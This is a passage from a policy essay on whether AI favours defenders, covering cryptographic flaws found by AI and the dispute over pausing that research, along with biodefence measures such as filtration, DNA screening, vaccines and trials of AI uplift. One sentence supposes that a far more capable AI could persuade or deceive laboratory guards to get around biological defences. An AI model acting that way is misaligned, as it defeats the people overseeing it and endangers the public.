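In July, Anthropic could publish such discoveries openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In remarks that Willison (2026) reposted, Green said the timing could hardly be better. Organizations are moving to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, so AI can test the new methods before people depend on them.

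In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the federal post-quantum standards. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

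The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company paused.

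In their statement, the companies announced no pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom they cite, had argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies did restrict access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

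The two positions are easier to reconcile if finding a weakness is treated separately from developing a practical attack. Evidence that a method is weak may be enough to justify replacing it. Further work on the most efficient way to break it would help attackers more than defenders, although some of that work is needed to judge how urgent the replacement is.

The discovery has already served as a warning to Anthropic and OpenAI, which moved their own systems' switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. But secrecy makes the warning harder for others to use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the statement names no affected algorithm. Without that information, an organization that cannot replace everything at once doesn't know where to start. The Brief also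 notes that two official notices on December 2 sounded quite different. One, from three federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the other, from the NSA alone, described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

New encryption also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. A spy agency that later learns to break the old method can read them. In this respect, discovering how to break an encryption method helps attackers more than discovering an ordinary software flaw does.

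### Would better cyber defense provoke rivals?

Unlike a missile shield, safer browsers and hospital networks could not block anyone's nuclear retaliation. A fix for Linux or Firefox also protects Russian and Chinese users once they install it. Software makers routinely share such fixes, whereas Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share SDI. Better protection for the networks that control nuclear weapons could strengthen crisis stability, because a government that trusts its own networks has less reason to fire early. The main defense that a rival might see as a threat is the security of AI laboratories, because the rival might want to be able to sabotage them.

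The tools that find flaws worry a rival more than the fixes do. In May, Anthropic knew of well over a thousand flaws in open-source software that had no confirmed fix, and people in China use much of the same software. A Chinese planner can't verify that Anthropic tells only the software's makers and its own partners. The NSA's role in the cryptography dispute makes this even harder, because the agency both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and it might want a discovery kept quiet for either purpose. Martin reports that China's top intelligence official has voiced concern about American AI models.

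A rival would probably respond by building similar tools and keeping secret the flaws it found. If that happens, it will be hard to tell how much Glasswing or Daybreak contributed, because China had strong reasons to develop capable AI before either program existed. The programs would give rivals less reason to worry if the companies reported flaws to foreign software makers as promptly as to American ones and published how long each repair took.

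## AI and the defense against engineered pathogens

A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, but someone has to make and deliver every mask, vaccine dose and air filter, and install the filters. AI can therefore do less to speed up biological defense than computer security. But an imperfect defense can stop an epidemic completely, an advantage that missile defense never had.

### How a leaky defense ends an epidemic

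If a shield stops half of the warheads in an attack, the other half still destroy their targets. If a defense prevents half of all infections in an outbreak, it also prevents the infections that would have followed from them. Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If protective measures cut transmission by a fraction c, the number becomes

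R × (1 − c)

An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so transmission has to fall by more than 1 − 1/R. If R is 2, a cut of just over half is enough. The table starts with 1,000 cases and leaves out immunity acquired during the outbreak.

| Cut in transmission | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1,024,000 |
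| 40% | 1.2 | about 6,200 |
| 55% | 0.9 | about 350 |
| 70% | 0.6 | about 6 |

Even the 40 percent cut, which doesn't end the outbreak, prevents more than 99 percent of the cases in the tenth round. If each round took five days, people would have about seven weeks to prepare stronger measures. Two weak measures can also end an outbreak together. If each independently cuts transmission by 30 percent, they bring an R of 2 down to 0.98 (2 × 0.7 × 0.7), just below the threshold of 1.

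The more contagious a disease is, the more defenders must cut transmission to stop it from spreading. An R of 5 requires a cut of more than 80 percent, and someone who engineers a pathogen may be trying to raise R. Diseases such as anthrax hardly ever pass from person to person, so there is no chain of infection to break. Partial protection against them still saves lives, but only in proportion to the number of people it covers.

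The five questions drawn from missile defense give different answers for the main kinds of biological defense.

| Question | Clean air and masks | Early detection | Screening of DNA orders | Fast vaccines and drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is extra defense cheaper than extra attack? | Yes for each new airborne pathogen, after a large initial cost | Often, if the system can notice unfamiliar pathogens | Yes, if nearly all suppliers screen | Often not, since each pathogen may need a new product |
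| Does it threaten retaliation? | Not nuclear retaliation | Not nuclear retaliation | Not nuclear retaliation | Not nuclear retaliation, though a private supply could make a biological attack safer for its owner |
| Can the same tool attack? | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | The research behind it can |
| Has it faced an adversary who adapts? | Only natural germs | Only natural germs | Yes, in tests | Mostly natural germs |
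| Does partial success help? | Yes | Yes, if officials act on the warning | Somewhat, but one missed order may be enough | Yes |

### Clean air and masks

A good mask or filter catches particles regardless of which pathogen they carry, so defenders do not need to know in advance which one to expect. At an assumed price of $30, a reusable respirator for each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $10 billion in total. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, the extra satellites Golden Dome would need for each missile an enemy added to a salvo would cost more than that. The same respirators could also be used against a second airborne pathogen.

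Far-ultraviolet light, a newer option, kills germs in the air at a wavelength of 222 nanometers but hardly penetrates human skin. Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber whose ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Five lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4 percent, as much as adding 184 air changes an hour would have.

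The benefit of ultraviolet lamps shrinks as the tests get closer to ordinary life. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. About 35 percent of the animals caught the infection when the air was untreated, but fewer than 10 percent did when lamps shone across the upper part of the ward. In a trial in four Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put lamps in shared areas and recorded about 9 percent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

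Air-cleaning lamps in a dining room can't protect someone who catches a cold from a nurse in a bedroom. Suppose two-thirds of transmission happens in public buildings, and clean air prevents 70 percent of it there. Total transmission would fall by about 47 percent, lowering an R of 2 to about 1.07. An outbreak shrinks only when R is below 1, so people would still need to wear masks or stay home when sick.

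Buterin imagines such a combination in use in 2042. In his scenario, filters have already slowed a new virus, pocket testers warn people when it is in the air, and the outbreak ends because 60 percent of people wear a mask after a warning and stay home if they test positive. If those people stopped infecting anyone, R would fall to 40 percent of its previous value, so the plan would work only if the filters had already brought R below 2.5.

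AI might help engineers design better filters and lamps, but most of the delay comes from manufacturing them and getting millions of building owners to install them. OpenAI's biological defense plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), lists clean air and respiratory protection among the technologies AI may speed up, but it also says that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinical systems and trust.

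### BioWatch and the problem of early warning

Early warning matters a lot when cases keep doubling. If each infected person infects two others on average, with five days between rounds of infection, an outbreak that officials notice 20 days sooner is one-sixteenth the size.

The American BioWatch program was meant to provide such a warning. In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that the government was deploying "the nation's first early warning network of sensors to detect biological attack". Machines in more than 30 cities drew air through filters, which technicians collected, usually once a day, and took to a laboratory. A result could arrive as late as 36 hours after a release. The laboratories tested for a short list of known agents, so they could have missed a newly engineered one.

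From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch produced 149 positive results, and officials linked none of them to an attack. Some came from harmless soil and water bacteria related to the dangerous ones. These natural look-alikes caused the same problem for BioWatch that decoys cause for missile defense.

GAO, which had also audited Patriot and GMD, reported in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security could not reliably say what BioWatch was able to detect. The department had put the system into service without first setting technical standards, and had canceled a faster, automated version in 2014. Like GMD, BioWatch was rushed into service after a frightening event, and its owners tried to work out afterwards what it could do. BioWatch cost far less than GMD and gave no foreign government a reason to build more weapons. The harm was mostly wasted money and a risk that local officials would learn to ignore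 the alarm.

A better system would look for anything unusual. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a wastewater sample, and AI can help pick out sequences that are spreading quickly. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat the Covid pandemic as a stress test that American monitoring failed. Faster analysis would fix only some of what went wrong, because somebody still has to collect samples in enough places and officials have to be willing to act on an uncertain signal.

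### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers buy custom DNA from specialized companies, many of which compare each order with databases of dangerous genes and check who the customer is. AI can improve this screening by predicting what a sequence would do, even if it resembles nothing in the databases. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first companies to receive OpenAI's biology model for defensive work, is building such a system.

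AI also helps attackers. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on a test of evading screening. Screeners can patch their tools much as software makers do. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported finding gaps in several screening tools and privately helping the tools' makers close most of them before publishing.

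Screening fails differently from clean air because, even if 90 percent of suppliers screen carefully, a customer they turn away can try the other 10 percent. The pace of progress in screening therefore depends more on laws and agreement between countries than on software quality.

### Vaccines in a hundred days

AI can speed up vaccine design. In June 2026, Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* reported that a University of Cambridge vaccine was the first designed entirely by AI to be tested in humans.

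However, trials and manufacturing delayed the Covid vaccines much more than design did. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, about 11 months later. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Governments can shorten some of the remaining time by testing a general method in advance and keeping factories ready, but researchers still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill less often.

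The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccines, aims to have a new vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat. An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola, shows how far off that goal is. The outbreak was already under way when OpenAI offered CEPI its biology model on May 29, 2026. By September 13, 107 days later, it had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, and there was still no licensed vaccine, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). Candidate vaccines existed, but they had to be tested in trials during the epidemic.

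A working product may also go unused because nobody can make money from it. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity researcher Moulange recalls that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Moulange also complains that scientists often announce that an AI tool will speed up vaccine development without asking whether developers need it.

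### What AI has changed so far

The best evidence about attackers comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked with harmless materials on tasks that model parts of producing a virus. About half could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the others had only the internet.

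| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a one-quarter reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to hold and handle things.

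The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A 2026 study cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on work done entirely at a computer. In a January 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Moulange said he thinks AI gives the biggest boost to people in the middle, such as PhD students and other highly skilled people, who can't do everything themselves but know enough to benefit from help. He said beginners were the wrong group to worry about most. The trial is therefore reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it is little evidence of what a trained biologist could do with AI today.

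Nobody has done an equally careful trial with defenders. Moulange would like to see one in which government and industry experts develop countermeasures with and without the newest models.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program would be a natural place to try it. The program gives vetted organizations free access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the launch announcement, lists Fourth Eon, CEPI, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory among the first users. Livermore plans to use the model to help find promising countermeasures, and the Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen enzymes.

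Access has grown quickly. In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organizations around the world, according to an update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), and in October it offered sponsored access to academic laboratories. OpenAI has delivered a tool, but its announcements describe what partners intend to do with it and give no figures for how much sooner anyone found an outbreak or finished a vaccine. OpenAI promises in its plan to measure such outcomes and to distinguish "promising demonstrations from validated progress". Until it does, there will be less public evidence of results for this program than for Glasswing, for which Anthropic published a count of flaws.

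### The case that attackers keep the advantage

Many specialists think that biology favors attackers and that AI will not change this. The best-known statement of this view is a 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*. Its summary, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, lists four differences that favor the attacker and one that barely favors the defender.

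A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to make and deliver a vaccine. Making a small amount of a pathogen is also far cheaper than making billions of vaccine doses. Attackers can choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens or engineer new ones, and they can keep trying until someone stops them. But defenders have more money and better laboratories, and they can work in the open.

Moulange concludes that tools which help both sides equally, such as those for protein design, are not good enough, because the attacker gains more from them. Many such tools are already public. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that judged 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools to have high potential for misuse. More than 60 percent of those were fully open source.

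Most of the RAND argument describes a race between a pathogen and a vaccine. It is convincing about that race but weaker against protection that is already in place. Unlike a vaccine, a filter doesn't have to be invented after the attack, and it works whichever of 1,500 pathogens the attacker picked. Defenders also don't have to stop every release if each outbreak dies out after a few hundred cases. The attacker's cost advantage partly remains, because somebody has to pay for the filters years before an attack. Hardly anyone has done so yet, so attackers have the advantage today, even if defenders could take it away.

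Some AI safety researchers expect that an AI far more capable than people could find a way around any biological defense. Moulange answers that even such an AI would need DNA, a laboratory and probably people to work in it, and that defenders can guard each of these. His argument is stronger if the AI is only somewhat ahead of its opponents, because one that is far ahead might persuade or deceive the people who guard the laboratory.

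### Protecting only one's own people

Biological defense most resembles missile defense when it protects only one country. Fear that the disease would spread back to the attacker has been one reason not to use contagious weapons. Suppose that a disease would kill a million people in the country that released it and a million in its rival (invented figures). If the attacker had secretly prepared a vaccine that prevented 90 percent of deaths, it would lose 100,000 people and its rival would still lose a million. The vaccine would make attacking less dangerous for the attacker, as the walls did in the example of the three invented countries.

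Several things limit this danger. The virus might mutate until the vaccine no longer worked, and it would probably spread to the attacker's allies. A nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate if it worked out who was responsible. A government could hardly vaccinate its whole population against an unknown disease without anyone noticing, although it might protect its soldiers. The parallel is therefore weaker for a deliberate war between great powers than for an attack by a government that expects to stay unidentified.

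Suspicion is the more immediate problem, because research on defense can look much like research on weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows work for protective purposes, and it has no inspectors to check whether work is protective. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret weapons program. Moulange notes that many people who worked in that program believed they were making vaccines, which suggests that foreign intelligence services had little chance of telling the difference.

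Democracies have caused suspicion too. In July 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention. That September, The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and built a small plant to learn whether terrorists could produce biological agents. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, and they may well have been right. If American spies had found the same projects in Russia or Iran, officials in Washington would probably have called them a weapons program.

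Growing talk of deterrence could add to this suspicion. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND now presents public health preparedness as a way to deter attacks. CEPI showed a NATO biodefense panel how its rapid-vaccine work could serve the alliance's aims, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2025). Both are reasonable ways to win support from people with defense budgets, but a Russian planner may be more wary of a vaccine program that its supporters describe as part of NATO's defenses.

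### Would openness solve it?

Publishing vaccine instructions, as Buterin proposes, would remove the advantage of a private vaccine and let foreign scientists see what the work was for. Publication is much closer to a real version of Reagan's offer to share SDI, because a country that receives a vaccine recipe can check it and make its own supply without relying on the giver's continued goodwill.

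A vaccine design is of little use without factories to produce it, though. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Worldwide protection would require factories in more regions and money to run them between emergencies. OpenAI's program is only partly open to the world. Qualified applicants anywhere can ask to join, but at launch it offered government access only to the United States and its allies.

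Openness can also help attackers, so CEPI is trying to balance open access against the risk of misuse in its AI system for designing vaccines. A government that publishes one program could still hide another, so openness reassures rivals best when foreign scientists can also visit the laboratories.

Cleaner indoor air avoids most of these difficulties. A country that alone had it would also be safer from its own weapon, but it could not refit millions of buildings in secret, and a rival could buy the same filters without knowing which pathogen might be used. Vaccines and drugs need more care. Governments that fund them could start by publishing what each one is for and reserving part of the supply for countries that cannot make their own.
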